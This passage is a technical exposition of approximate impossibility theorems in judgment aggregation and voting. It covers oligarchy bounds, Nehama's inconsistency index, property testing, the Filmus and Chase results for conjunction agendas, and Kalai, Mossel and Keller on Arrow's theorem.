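If a premise needs the votes of k oligarchs, and each independently says yes with probability 1/2, the group accepts it with probability 2⁻ᵏ. If the group must accept each premise with probability at least ε, a matching oligarchy must satisfy 2⁻ᵏ ≥ ε, so it has at most log₂(1/ε) members. For ε = 0.1 this is 3.3, so the oligarchy has at most three members, whatever the size of the electorate. An approximate match barely changes the bound. If the rule accepts a premise at least 10 percent of the time and differs from an oligarchy there on at most 3 percent of profiles, the oligarchy accepts it at least 7 percent of the time and still has at most three members.

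This affects the unanimity rule, the only non-empty oligarchy that treats all voters alike. A court of nine that uses it accepts each premise in one of every 512 profiles, so under impartial culture it gives almost the same results as a court that always answers 000. With ε = 0.1 and more than three judges, no oligarchy gives every judge the same power.

A related bound from Nehama applies to any function f of n voters, whether or not it is an oligarchy. Nehama defines a voter's *ignorability* as the probability that f returns yes given that the voter says no. This probability is zero for a member of an oligarchy. If f returns yes with probability at least ε, then at most 1 + log₂(1/ε) voters have an ignorability of ε/n or less.

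To prove this, suppose there are s such voters. They all vote yes with probability 2⁻ˢ. Otherwise at least one of them votes no. For each of them, the probability that the voter votes no and f still returns yes is at most ε/(2n). These probabilities sum to at most ε/2 because s ≤ n. So ε ≤ 2⁻ˢ + ε/2, and rearranging gives the bound. For ε = 0.1, at most four voters can come this close to having a veto.

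### Rules that are only nearly independent

Most approximation theorems assume exact independence, so the rule is still a list of functions, one per issue. Nehama shows that this assumption loses little generality, because any rule for m issues with a dependency index of δ is within 2mδ of some independent rule.

For each issue and each list of votes on it, the new rule gives the answer that the old rule gives more often across all profiles with those votes. Suppose the old rule says yes with probability p on those profiles. The new rule then differs from it with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and redrawing the rest of the profile changes the old rule's answer with probability 2p(1 − p). The larger of p and 1 − p lies between 1/2 and 1, so on any one issue the distance between the rules is at least half the dependency index and at most the index. This is slightly sharper than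 Nehama's bound, and summing over the issues gives mδ in place of 2mδ. Premise-based voting satisfies these bounds, since its distance of 3/32 from an independent rule lies between half its index, 7/96, and its index, 7/48.

Nehama then combines this step with any theorem about independent rules. Suppose that, on some agenda with three issues, every independent rule with an inconsistency index of at most 1 percent is within 10 percent of an exact rule. Let F be a rule with a dependency index of 0.1 percent and an inconsistency index of 0.4 percent. By Nehama's bound, some independent rule H is within 0.6 percent of F. H can be inconsistent only where F is inconsistent or where the two rules differ, so its inconsistency index is at most 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 percent. By the theorem, some exact rule is within 10 percent of H, and therefore within 10.6 percent of F.

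The argument works for every agenda and does not depend on the number of voters. It requires a dependency index well below the inconsistency that the theorem tolerates, and premise-based voting, whose index is at least 7/48, is far from meeting this requirement. The argument therefore does not rule out consistent procedures that depart substantially from independence. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) contains a parallel reduction for elections that choose only a winner. It turns a rule whose choice between two candidates depends little on the third into a nearly consistent ranking rule, to which an approximate form of Arrow's theorem applies.

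Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach*, always require the output to be a proper ranking and relax only independence, which they consider slightly less natural than the other conditions. In their version of independence, a candidate's position in the group's ranking may depend only on the positions that voters give that candidate, not on pairwise comparisons. This is the earlier problem of sorting objects into equally many categories, with candidates as objects and positions as categories. With three or more candidates, the exact rules are therefore the constant ones and those that apply a fixed rearrangement of positions to one voter's ranking.

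Near-independence can be measured by redrawing one voter's ranking at a time and finding the probability that a given candidate keeps the same position in that voter's ranking but changes position in the group's. These probabilities are added over all voters and candidates. If the total is at most ε and there are m candidates, the rule lies within a constant times m⁸ε of an exact one. The number of voters does not appear in the bound, although it affects how hard it is to keep the total small.

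### Voters who do not choose at random

Nehama calls impartial culture, the assumption that voters pick their opinions uniformly at random, "certainly unrealistic". Some assumption about the distribution of profiles is needed, because for any rule that is consistent on at least one profile, we can choose a distribution under which it never fails. Nehama defends impartial culture by arguing that a lower bound on failure under it carries over to other distributions. If a distribution gives every profile at least a tenth of its uniform probability, the rule fails at least a tenth as often as it does under impartial culture.

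This reply covers a group that behaves like an impartial culture a tenth of the time and in any other way the rest of the time. It is much weaker for large groups whose members lean slightly in one direction. Suppose each judge answers 111 with probability 0.4 and each of the other three combinations with probability 0.2, instead of 0.25 for all four. With n judges, the guaranteed share is then 0.8ⁿ, which is about half for three judges and about two in ten billion for a hundred.

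Proving the theorems directly for other distributions is more convincing. *On reverse hypercontractivity* (2011) contains an approximate Arrow theorem for voters who draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, which can be any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability. Filmus likewise allows unequal probabilities when a group sorts objects, as long as every permitted classification has positive probability and the named categories are interchangeable.

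Majority voting can do worse than it does under impartial culture. List's *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* identifies conditions under which the probability of the doctrinal paradox approaches 1 as the group grows, and conditions under which it approaches 0. For example, if each judge answers 111 with probability 0.4, and 100 and 010 with probability 0.3 each, then about 70 percent of a large court will accept each premise but only about 40 percent will accept liability, so the majority almost always contradicts the law. If the probability of 111 rises to 0.6, it almost never does.

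In all these models, voters still form their opinions independently of one another. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, drop this assumption because real voters influence one another directly and through the media. In their model, a profile becomes less likely the more its voters disagree about pairs of candidates, and a number β sets the strength of this effect. Impartial culture is the case β = 0. Whatever β is, each voter taken alone is equally likely to hold any ranking.

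| Strength of conformity, β | Probability of a majority cycle with three candidates and very many voters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| Above 0.75 | 0% in the limit |

They prove that when β is below 0.75, every independent rule that is far from the exact list fails with at least a fixed positive probability, however many voters there are. When β is above 0.75, the probability of a cycle under majority voting shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. Majority voting is then nearly consistent without being close to a dictatorship or a certificate rule, so the approximate theorem is false for such electorates. However, if each voter is influenced by only one other person, the theorem holds at every strength of influence.

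The objection therefore refutes any claim that approximate theorems predict how often real elections go wrong. The theorems are still relevant, because a group that adopts a rule for many unknown future questions cannot count on its members to agree strongly enough.

### Testing a rule

Computer scientists study a similar problem called *property testing*, which is to tell from a few random queries whether a large object, such as a function with trillions of inputs, has some property or is far from having it. Nehama's two indices are the failure rates of such tests. The test for consistency is to draw a random profile and check whether the group's answers are permitted. The test for independence on an issue is to draw a random profile, redraw the voters' answers on the other issues, and check whether the group's answer on that issue changes. A rule that fails a test 1 percent of the time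 has less than a 5 percent chance of passing it 300 times in a row, regardless of the number of voters.

Each test detects its own property well, but a rule close to some consistent rule and close to some independent rule may be far from every rule that is both, as majority voting with three judges illustrates. The approximation question is whether a rule that almost always passes all the tests must be close to one that is both consistent and independent. Nehama points out that the answer was already known for one agenda, in a different form. In the early 1990s Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld analyzed a test of whether a function satisfies f(x⊕y) = f(x)⊕f(y). This is the consistency test for the exclusive-or agenda when the group uses the same function on every issue.

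Parnas, Ron and Samorodnitsky proposed testing whether a function is a dictatorship by checking that it returns yes half the time and that f(x∧y) = f(x)∧f(y) on random inputs. A function that passes perfectly must be a dictatorship by the size bound, since an oligarchy that returns yes half the time has log₂ 2 = 1 member. The three researchers could not analyze the test for functions that pass only nearly always, and used a less natural test instead. Filmus and colleagues later proved that the original test works too.

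## Nearly consistent rules for a conjunction are nearly oligarchies

A court that decides every issue separately contradicts the law at some profile unless its rule is an oligarchy or a certificate rule. Nehama proved the first theorem about courts that contradict it only rarely. Take an independent rule (f, g, h) for n voters, with f for premise A, g for premise B and h for the conclusion, and let ε be its inconsistency index. Then some independent and consistent rule lies at a distance of less than

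10 × (n²ε)^(1/5)

from it. If the group accepts each premise often enough, that rule is an oligarchy. Otherwise it is a certificate rule that always rejects one premise and the conclusion.

The bound is weak, and it weakens further as the electorate grows. To guarantee a distance below 0.1 for ten voters, it requires an inconsistency index below 10⁻¹². But ten voters have only 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 profiles, so a rule that fails at a single profile has an index of about 10⁻⁶. Any rule that meets the requirement is therefore fully consistent, and the exact theorem already covers it. For this distance, the bound cannot add anything to the exact theorem with fewer than 22 voters. With three premises, the bound is 15 × (n²ε)^(1/11), and the required index for ten voters falls to about 10⁻²⁶.

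### One voter at a time

Nehama's proof uses two numbers for each voter. A voter's *influence* on a function is the probability, over random votes, that switching this voter's vote changes the result. A voter's ignorability, introduced earlier, is the probability that the function returns yes given that this voter votes no. In an oligarchy, members have an ignorability of zero and everyone else has an influence of zero. In a nearly consistent rule, the product of the two is nearly zero:

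(voter's ignorability for f) × (voter's influence on g) ≤ 4ε.

This is a quantitative version of the argument that, in the exact case, any voter who ever matters has a veto. Voter i rejects A half the time. If the group accepts A anyway and i's vote on B decides whether the group accepts B, one of i's two votes on B produces a contradiction, and i casts that vote half the time. The index is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 times the product of i's ignorability and influence. With three judges and majority voting, each judge has an ignorability of 1/4 and an influence of 1/2, so the product is 1/8, well within the limit of 4 × 3/32 = 3/8.

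Suppose the group accepts each premise with probability at least Δ. By the bound in the previous section, at most 1 + log₂(1/Δ) voters have an ignorability of Δ/n or less for f, and the same holds for g. Let J be the set of voters who meet this condition for f, g or both. By the product inequality, every voter outside J has an influence below 4nε/Δ on both functions, so the influences of these voters on each function add up to less than 4n²ε/Δ.

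Nehama then replaces f with a function that depends only on the votes of J and returns f's more frequent answer given those votes. This changes the result with at most the probability just computed, and the same is true for g. Because the two new functions depend only on J, their inconsistency index, with the best choice of h, is a whole multiple of 4 to the power −|J|, and J is small enough that this power is at least Δ⁴/16. An index below Δ⁴/16 must therefore be zero, and by the exact theorem both functions are then the same oligarchy.

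If the group accepts some premise with probability below Δ, the rule is close to a certificate rule that always rejects that premise. Nehama chooses Δ = 4 × (n²ε)^(1/5) to balance the two cases.

### Three versions of the bound

Sources differ on the rate. In Nehama's 2018 text, the formal theorem has a fifth root, but the introduction has a fourth root. Filmus and colleagues credit Nehama with a distance of order (nε)^(1/3). The abstract of the journal version, *Approximately classic judgement aggregation*, gives no rate.

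The proof above gives the fifth root, and two small changes to it give the cube root, up to a logarithmic factor. The first change raises the cutoff for ignorability from Δ/n to Δ/k, where k is the smallest whole number above 1 + log₂(1/Δ). If k voters fell under the higher cutoff, the argument for the previous section's bound would still show that f returns yes with probability below Δ, contrary to assumption. So fewer than k voters fall under it, and k replaces one of the two factors of n.

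The other change is a smaller J. A voter with so little ignorability for g has an influence of at least Δ on g and so, by the product inequality, an ignorability of at most 4ε/Δ for f. For small ε, the same voters therefore matter for both premises, so J is half as large as Nehama allows for. This raises the smallest possible nonzero index from Δ⁴/16 to Δ²/4.

With ten voters and a distance of about 0.1, the revised proof requires an index below about 6 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻¹². With a hundred voters it requires 6 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻¹⁴.

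The dependence on n remains because the proof considers one voter at a time, and so does not account for the combined effect of many voters who each have little influence. In a majority vote among 10,001 people, each voter has an influence of 0.8 percent and an ignorability of almost 1/2. The product inequality then gives a lower bound of only 0.1 percent on the inconsistency index, which is actually about 25 percent.

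### Averaging over the votes on the other premise

Filmus and colleagues removed the dependence on n. For every distance δ there is an ε, the same for all electorates, such that any independent rule with an inconsistency index of at most ε fits one of two descriptions:

- f, g and h are all δ-close to the same oligarchy, possibly the empty one;
- h and at least one of f and g are δ-close to the function that always returns no.

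The theorem measures each function's distance over the votes on that function's own issue. Voters can accept each premise with any fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1, not just one half, as long as each voter's opinions on A and B are independent.

The proof starts from an averaging operator T, defined by

Th(x) = the average of h(x∧y) over random y.

Th(x) is the probability that the group accepts the conclusion when the votes on A are x and the votes on B are random. Equivalently, it is the average value of h when each yes in x is changed to a no with probability 1/2. If the rule is consistent, h(x∧y) = f(x)∧g(y), and averaging over y gives Th = λf, where λ is the probability that g returns yes. If the index is ε, Th and λf differ by at most ε on average.

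When the group uses one function f for all three issues, the equation becomes Tf = λf. A function f that satisfies this is called an *eigenfunction* of T, and λ is its eigenvalue. The oligarchy of k voters is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 2⁻ᵏ, because if all k vote yes in x, they all still vote yes in x∧y with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and if any of them votes no in x, that voter also votes no in x∧y.

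Oligarchies are also the only nonzero eigenfunctions with yes/no values. We can write any function in exactly one way as a sum of oligarchies with numerical coefficients. For example, "voter 1 or voter 2" is the dictatorship of voter 1 plus that of voter 2 minus the oligarchy of both. T multiplies each term by 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the size of its coalition, so all the coalitions in an eigenfunction have the same size. If exactly the members of one of these coalitions vote yes, every other term is 0 and the function equals that coalition's coefficient. The coefficient is not 0, so it must be 1. If everyone votes yes, the function equals the number of coalitions, which must therefore also be 1.

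### Hybrids

With rounding errors allowed, the equation has solutions that do not resemble oligarchies. Filmus and colleagues give an example for a large electorate. When about half of the electorate votes yes, f returns yes if at least one of voters 1 and 2 votes yes. On all other lists, f returns yes if exactly one of the two does.

Nearly every list x of votes on a premise has about half yes votes, and nearly every list x∧y has about a quarter, so f almost always acts as "or" on the two voters' votes on a premise and as "exactly one" on their votes on the conclusion. If neither voter accepts A, neither accepts the conclusion, and f returns no. If one or both accept A, exactly one of them accepts the conclusion with probability 1/2. Tf is therefore approximately f/2, but "or" differs from every oligarchy and every constant function on at least a quarter of all lists.

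The hybrid doesn't contradict the theorem, because it is not nearly consistent. It accepts each premise with probability 3/4, so near-consistency would require an eigenvalue of about 3/4. It violates the law at 3/16 of all profiles. But the example shows that the equation alone is not enough, and that a single function can behave like one function on the premises and an unrelated one on the conclusion.

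Filmus and colleagues therefore solve the equation Th = λf with separate functions for the two roles. Apart from zero, every exact solution is defined by disjoint groups of voters, which need not include every voter. The function f returns yes if every group has at least one yes vote, and h returns yes if every group has an odd number of yes votes. If every group has one member, f and h are the same oligarchy. The hybrid is the case of one group with two members.

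### From a large electorate to a few voters

The main step is to show that f depends almost entirely on a few voters. T changes half of the yes votes to no at random, so any dependence of h on the combined votes of a set of people shrinks exponentially in Th with the size of the set. Since f is nearly Th divided by λ, f also depends very little on the combined votes of large sets. Theorems by Jean Bourgain and by Guy Kindler and Shmuel Safra show that a yes/no function of this kind is close to one that depends on a bounded number of voters, and the bound doesn't involve n.

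The rest resembles Nehama's rounding. Filmus and colleagues average h over the votes of all but a few voters, which leaves a problem about those few. If the error is small enough compared with the number of ways they can vote, f must have the same form as an exact solution.

The conclusion function of a nearly consistent rule is nearly monotonic, which helps exclude the hybrids. Suppose that adding voter i's yes to the votes on the conclusion changed the group's verdict from yes to no. Before the change, i may have rejected only A or only B. If i rejected only A, the group accepted the conclusion while i voted yes on B, so a consistent group accepted B. By the same reasoning, if i rejected only B, the group accepted A. So when i accepts both premises and the other voters' judgments stay the same, the group accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion, which is inconsistent.

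At least one of these three profiles is therefore inconsistent, and all three are equally likely. For each voter, the probability of such a reversal is at most 12ε, regardless of the number of voters. The "exactly one" rule has frequent reversals, because a second yes vote changes its answer from yes to no. When reversals are this rare, oligarchies and constant functions are the only possibilities under the theorem of Filmus and colleagues.

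Their method also covers courts that apply the law only some of the time. Suppose a court uses one monotonic function f for every issue and almost never finds liability unless it accepts both premises. Suppose also that when it does accept both, it finds liability with about the same probability q, whichever judges voted for A. Then f is close to an oligarchy or a constant, and q is close to 1. So no such court can follow the law 70 percent of the time regardless of who voted for A.

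If the probability only has to be at least q, f must still be close to a monotonic function of a few voters, but it need not be an oligarchy. For example, f could be a majority vote by a fixed panel of three. When the panel accepts B, it always accepts liability if all three members accept A, and half the time if only two do.

### Redrawing half the votes at once

Chase and colleagues found another proof, closer to Nehama's. Nehama switches the vote on B of one person who rejected A, while Chase and colleagues redraw the votes on B of nearly everyone who rejected A, about half of the electorate. All these people still reject the conclusion, so the group's answer on it doesn't change. The probability that the group accepts A and changes its answer on B is therefore at most 2ε.

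This conflicts with a theorem known as "It Ain't Over Till It's Over". Suppose no single voter has much influence on g and both answers are reasonably common. Then, for almost every choice of the half and almost every set of votes by the others, redrawing the half's votes has a real chance of changing the outcome. So if the group accepts A reasonably often, either g is nearly constant or some voters have substantial influence.

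To deal with the influential voters, the proof uses a lemma by Chris Jones. The lemma gives a set of voters, of bounded size, such that once their votes are known, the remaining voters almost always have little influence. The argument then applies to the remaining voters and shows that g depends almost entirely on the voters in the set. The last step is again to round to an exact solution.

### Testing for a dictator

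Parnas, Ron and Samorodnitsky proposed a test for whether f is a dictatorship but could not analyze it. The theorem supplies the analysis. The tester estimates how often f returns yes, draws random lists x and y, and checks whether f(x∧y) = f(x)∧f(y). If f almost always passes this check, it is δ-close to a constant or an oligarchy.

Suppose f returns yes between 45 and 55 percent of the time and δ is 0.1. A constant function differs from f on at least 45 percent of lists. An oligarchy with two or more members returns yes at most 25 percent of the time, so it differs from f on at least 20 percent. Both exceed 10 percent, so f must be close to a dictatorship.

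A tester who relied on Nehama's stated bound would have to detect an index of 10⁻²² to find out whether a function of a million voters is within 0.1 of a dictatorship, which would take about 10²² runs. By the theorem of Filmus and colleagues, the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of voters, but their proof gives no practical figure for it.

### How consistent a majority-like rule can be

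These theorems apply only when contradictions are very rare. Chase and colleagues also studied rules that produce contradictions more often. They asked how often f(x∧y) can equal f(x)∧f(y) if f does not correlate with the parity rule of any small group of voters. A function *correlates* with such a rule if it matches the rule, or its opposite, noticeably more than half the time. For a group of one, this means agreeing or disagreeing with that voter unusually often, and for the empty group, it means favoring one answer.

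Majority voting in a large electorate has almost no correlation with any of these. Among 10,001 voters, the majority agrees with any given voter about 50.4 percent of the time. As the electorate grows, the inconsistency index of majority voting tends to 1/4, so the group is consistent about 75 percent of the time. Filmus and colleagues conjectured that 75 percent was the upper limit for functions without such correlations.

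Chase and colleagues refuted the conjecture with a rule that uses majority voting on the premises and a lower threshold on the conclusion. An unusually high number of yes votes on the conclusion makes it more likely that majorities accept both premises, and the group does best to accept the conclusion when majorities probably accept both. With 10,000 voters, a calculation with normal distributions puts the threshold at about 2,540 yes votes. A single function can apply both thresholds, because lists with about 5,000 yes votes almost never occur for the conclusion. This rule is consistent at about 81.5 percent of profiles.

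They also proved that any function consistent at more than about 81.4975 percent of profiles, by any fixed margin, must correlate with the parity of a bounded number of voters. The proof replaces the vote totals with normally distributed variables, then uses a theorem by Joe Neeman to show that simple thresholds are the best choice.

| Rule in a very large electorate | Profiles without a contradiction |
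|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 100% |
| Majority of a fixed panel of three | 90.6% |
| Majority of a fixed panel of five | 85.4% |
| Majority on the premises, lower threshold on the conclusion | 81.5% |
| Majority of everyone | 75% |

Under impartial culture, a large group that accepts about half of all premises and gives no small set of members a special role contradicts itself on at least about 18.5 percent of profiles. Adjusting the threshold removes only about a quarter of majority voting's contradictions. A group can avoid contradictions by requiring a two-thirds majority on everything, but a large group then almost always says no, so its rule is nearly constant.

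Passing the 81.5 percent mark means only that some small group of voters matters more than the rest. The rule need not be nearly an oligarchy, since the panels of three and five pass the mark but decide by majority.

### How strong the bounds are

No general bound on the distance can be smaller than about the square root of the inconsistency index. Suppose ten judges form two subcommittees of five. The court accepts A if the first subcommittee is unanimous, accepts B if the second is, and always denies liability. The court contradicts the law only when all ten judges accept their own subcommittee's premise, which happens at one profile in 1,024. But the nearest exact rule, which always rejects one premise and the conclusion, differs from the court's rule at one profile in 32.

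The proven bounds that don't depend on n are much weaker. For the general equation Th = λf with two premises, Filmus and colleagues need an error of order exp(−exp(log²(1/δ))) to guarantee a distance of δ, with unspecified constants in the exponents. If these constants were 1, a distance of 0.1 would require an error of about 10⁻⁸⁷. For three or more premises, the corresponding expression is exp(−log²(1/δ)), which is about 0.005 for the same distance. They also prove a better rate for nearly monotonic functions, which include those of nearly consistent rules. They suspect the true dependence could be polynomial, like Nehama's but without the factor of n.

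The most recent general result, *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025), extends the theorem to more kinds of voters but does not improve the rate. It proves that nearly consistent rules are close to exactly consistent ones under any distribution that gives every permitted combination a positive probability. This covers the judges in an earlier example, who answer 111 with probability 0.4 and each of the other three combinations with probability 0.2. The 2019 theorem does not cover them because it requires opinions on A and B to be independent, and these judges accept each premise with probability 0.6 but both with probability 0.4 instead of 0.36.

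In exchange, the permitted inconsistency shrinks at a "tower" rate, meaning that its inverse is a stack of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height grows as the distance shrinks. Alekseev and Filmus prove much better rates for two special classes of agenda, but neither class includes the judges' agenda.

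## Nearly consistent rules for rankings and for other agendas

Gil Kalai proved an approximate theorem for rankings in *A Fourier-theoretic Perspective on the Condorcet Paradox and Arrow's Theorem* (2002), before there was one for courts. It covers three candidates, impartial culture and independent rules that are *balanced*, meaning that the group prefers each candidate of a pair with probability 1/2. The proof is short and gives usable numbers.

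### Kalai's formula

Suppose the group uses one balanced function f for "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". Write yes as 1 and no as −1, and let x, y and z be the lists of votes on the three issues. The group's preferences form a cycle when f(x), f(y) and f(z) are all equal. The sum f(x)f(y) + f(y)f(z) + f(z)f(x) is then 3, and otherwise it is −1. If C is the probability of a cycle, the sum averages 3C − (1 − C) = 4C − 1. The three products have the same average, so

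C = 1/4 + (3/4) × (average of f(x)f(y)).

To find that average, we write f as a sum of products of votes with numerical coefficients, which are unique. Three-voter majority, for instance, is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. The coefficient of a single vote xᵢ is the probability that the group agrees with voter i minus the probability that it disagrees. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, and a balanced function has no constant term.

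A voter gives the same answer to "a over b" and "b over c" in two of the six rankings and different answers in the other four, so the product of the two votes averages −1/3. Voters choose independently, so a product of k votes in f(x) contributes to the average only when it meets the product of the same k voters' votes in f(y), and then it contributes a factor of (−1/3)ᵏ. If Wₖ is the sum of the squared coefficients on products of k votes, we get

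C = 1/4 − W₁/4 + W₂/12 − W₃/36 + …

Every term after W₁ has a coefficient of at least −1/36, and the weights after W₁ add up to 1 − W₁. So C is at least (2/9)(1 − W₁), and the probability of a consistent outcome is at most 7/9 + (2/9)W₁.

| Rule | W₁ | Lower bound on cycles | Actual probability of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Majority of three voters | 0.75 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
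| Majority of five voters | 0.70 | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| Majority of a very large electorate | 0.64 | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| Parity rule of three voters | 0 | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The second row agrees with the earlier count of 12 cycles in 216 profiles, which is 1/18.

If cycles occur in a share ε of profiles, W₁ is at least 1 − 4.5ε, so f is nearly a weighted sum of single votes. Since f takes only the values 1 and −1, it can be close to such a sum only if one weight is close to 1 or −1. With two weights of 0.7, for example, the sum would be 1.4, 0 or −1.4. Ehud Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor proved that a balanced function lies within a constant times 1 − W₁ of a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship, so the distance is at most a constant times ε.

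The group may also use three different balanced functions. Products of two votes can then reduce the number of cycles, which weakens the bound on consistency to 5/6 + W/6, where W is the average of the three functions' single-voter weights. For the rule to be nearly consistent, each function must still be close to a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship. All three must follow the same voter or all three must oppose that voter, because any other combination gives a cycle at one-sixth or more of the profiles.

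Kalai also conjectured that majority voting produces the fewest cycles among balanced functions in which no voter has much influence, and later work proved this for large electorates. A lower threshold improves on majority voting for the judges, but no similar change helps with rankings, because all three comparisons receive the same share of yes votes.

### Removing the balance assumption

Many sensible rules are unbalanced. For example, a hiring committee may usually rank "leave the post empty" last. Without balance, f has a constant term and the calculation no longer works. Mossel reports several failed attempts to repair it, including his own. The conclusion must also change, because a rule that nearly always puts one candidate last produces few cycles without being close to a dictatorship.

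Mossel's theorem covers any number k of candidates and assumes only independence and impartial culture. If a rule's inconsistency index is small enough, the rule is close to one on Mossel's exact list, and how small the index must be does not depend on the number of voters. If the rule is also far from constant on every pair of candidates, the nearby rule is a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship.

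The proof for three candidates is a quantitative version of the argument about pivotal voters. Suppose voter 1 has some influence on "a over b" and voter 2 has some influence on "b over c". In the exact proof, one way of making both pivotal is enough to construct a cycle. Here the proof must show that both are pivotal at once with a probability that does not shrink as the electorate grows. This depends on the other voters' answers to the two questions, and those answers are correlated. By an inequality of Christer Borell, if each voter is pivotal with probability p, both are pivotal with probability at least a fixed power of p. Voters 1 and 2 then complete a cycle if they pick two particular rankings, which happens with probability 1/36.

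Two cases remain. If no voter has much influence on more than one comparison, Mossel replaces the votes with normally distributed variables and shows that cycles are reasonably common unless some candidate nearly always finishes first or last. If one voter has much influence on two or more comparisons, Mossel fixes that voter's ranking in each of the six possible ways and applies the previous case to the other voters.

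This argument gives a very weak bound. Even if the unspecified constant in the bound were 1, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 for three candidates would require an inconsistency index with more than 10⁴⁰ zeros after the decimal point. *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) proves a cubic bound under the same assumptions.

| Theorem | Candidates | Assumption besides independence | Inconsistency index | Distance from an exact rule |
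|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai | 3 | Balanced on every pair | Below ε | Below a constant × ε |
| Mossel | k | None | Below exp(−C/ε²¹) | Below k²ε |
| Mossel, for n voters | k | None (ε below 1/324) | Below ε³/(36n³) | At most 10k²ε |
| Keller | k | None | At most C × (ε/k²)³ | At most ε |

The cubic bound cannot be improved to a linear one that holds for all rules. Suppose the group always ranks a over c, and ranks a over b and b over c unless an overwhelming majority disagrees. The outcome is nearly always a, b, c. A cycle requires one overwhelming majority for b over a and another for c over b. Only voters who rank c, b, a belong to both, so each majority makes the other less likely.

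If we set the thresholds so that each exception occurs at 1 percent of profiles, a large electorate has a cycle at only about 3.5 profiles in a million. Yet the nearest exactly consistent rule, which drops one of the exceptions, differs from the group's rule at 1 percent of profiles. As the exceptions become rarer, the probability of a cycle falls roughly with the cube of the probability of an exception.

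For rules with a nearly constant function, Keller combines Borell's inequality with an upper bound on the same correlations. The proof uses Mossel's theorem for the remaining cases, which makes the constant C extremely small. The cubic bound gives the correct rate up to logarithmic factors, but no practical threshold for a real committee.

Keller also considers a weaker conclusion, that the group's function is close to a constant or a dictatorship on at least one pair. For this conclusion, an index of order ε to a power that approaches 9/8 guarantees a distance of at most ε, so the relation between the index and the distance is almost linear.

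### Exclusive or

For the panel that decides whether each of two witnesses lied and whether exactly one did, the expansion into products gives a linear bound without a balance assumption. This time, yes is −1 and no is 1, so the permitted combinations, 000, 011, 101 and 110, are exactly those whose three signs multiply to 1. If the rule (f, g, h) has an inconsistency index of ε, the product of the group's three answers therefore averages 1 − 2ε.

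Because the votes on the conclusion are the products of the votes on the premises, when we multiply out the three expansions, only terms with the same coalition in all three contribute to the average. The average is therefore the sum over coalitions of f's coefficient times g's times h's. The squared coefficients of g and of h each add up to 1, so this sum is at most the size of f's largest coefficient. Some coefficient of f is therefore at least 1 − 2ε in size, which means that f agrees with the parity rule of some coalition, or with its opposite, on at least a 1 − ε share of all lists of votes. The same holds for g and h.

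If ε is below 1/8, the three coalitions must be the same, since parity rules with different coalitions give inconsistent judgments at half of all profiles. The whole rule is therefore within 3ε of an exact one. Nehama proves more generally that the distance is at most mε for m issues whenever ε is below 1/6. If the rule is only ε-close to independent and ε-close to consistent, the distance is below m(2m + 3)ε, which is 27ε for the witnesses. This last bound holds for every affine agenda, including the one in which each of four candidates must win an odd number of comparisons.

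Three-voter majority has coefficients of 1/2 on each voter and −1/2 on the product of all three. The sum of their cubes is 1/4, so the index is 3/8, or 24 of the 64 profiles. In a large electorate, majority voting has almost no correlation with any parity rule, so its index tends to 1/2, the same rate of inconsistency as deciding each question by a coin flip.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's linearity test covers the case where the group uses the same function f on every issue. They reconstruct the parity rule by taking, for each list x, the most common value of f(x⊕y)⊕f(y) over all y. Nehama's proof follows a later analysis by Mihir Bellare and colleagues and adds the case where the group uses a different function on each issue.

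### Any single conclusion

Chase and colleagues extended these results to agendas with any conclusion that depends on a fixed number of premises. Their method for conjunctions, which redraws votes that cannot affect the conclusion, also works for every conclusion except exclusive or and its negation. For each of these conclusions, some premise becomes irrelevant when the other premises are answered in a certain way. A fixed share of the voters answer that way, and redrawing their votes on the irrelevant premise doesn't change anyone's vote on the conclusion. With exclusive or and its negation, every premise always matters, but the linearity theorem covers those two cases.

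Suppose first that the group must use a single function f on every issue. If the rule is nearly consistent, f is close to a constant, a dictatorship, an inverse dictatorship or the function of an exactly consistent rule, with one exception when the conclusion is "not all of the premises" and another when it is "none of the premises".

Suppose a vault was secure unless both of its locks failed. The voters decide whether the first lock failed (A), whether the second failed (B) and whether the vault was secure. The permitted combinations are 001, 011, 101 and 110, and the only consistent rules that use the same function for all three questions are dictatorships. Now let f return yes only if voters 1 and 2 both say yes when at most 60 percent of the electorate says yes, and if at least one of them does when more than 60 percent says yes.

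| | First lock failed | Second lock failed | Vault secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Usual share of yes votes in the electorate | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| What f does | "and" | "and" | "or" |
| Group answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The group finds that both locks failed exactly when voters 1 and 2 both accept A and B. Otherwise at least one of them considers the vault secure, and "or" returns yes. So the group contradicts itself only if the share of yes votes on some issue is on the wrong side of 60 percent. With 1,000 voters, this happens at fewer than one profile in a billion. But on a random list of premise votes, f almost always equals the "and" of the two voters, which differs from either voter's dictatorship on a quarter of all lists.

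The trick works only if the conclusion receives an unusual share of yes votes, so that f can in effect vary with the issue, and if some exact rule treats the premises and the conclusion differently. For "A and B" and "A or B", the oligarchies use the same function on all three issues, so varying f by issue doesn't help. For exclusive or, all the shares are 50 percent, so f cannot vary with the issue.

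Constant functions show the same effect more simply. If a group answers yes on an issue only when more than 60 percent of the voters do, it will nearly always answer 001, which is permitted. On a random list of premise votes, f then almost always returns no, but a function that always returned no on all three issues would give 000, which is not permitted.

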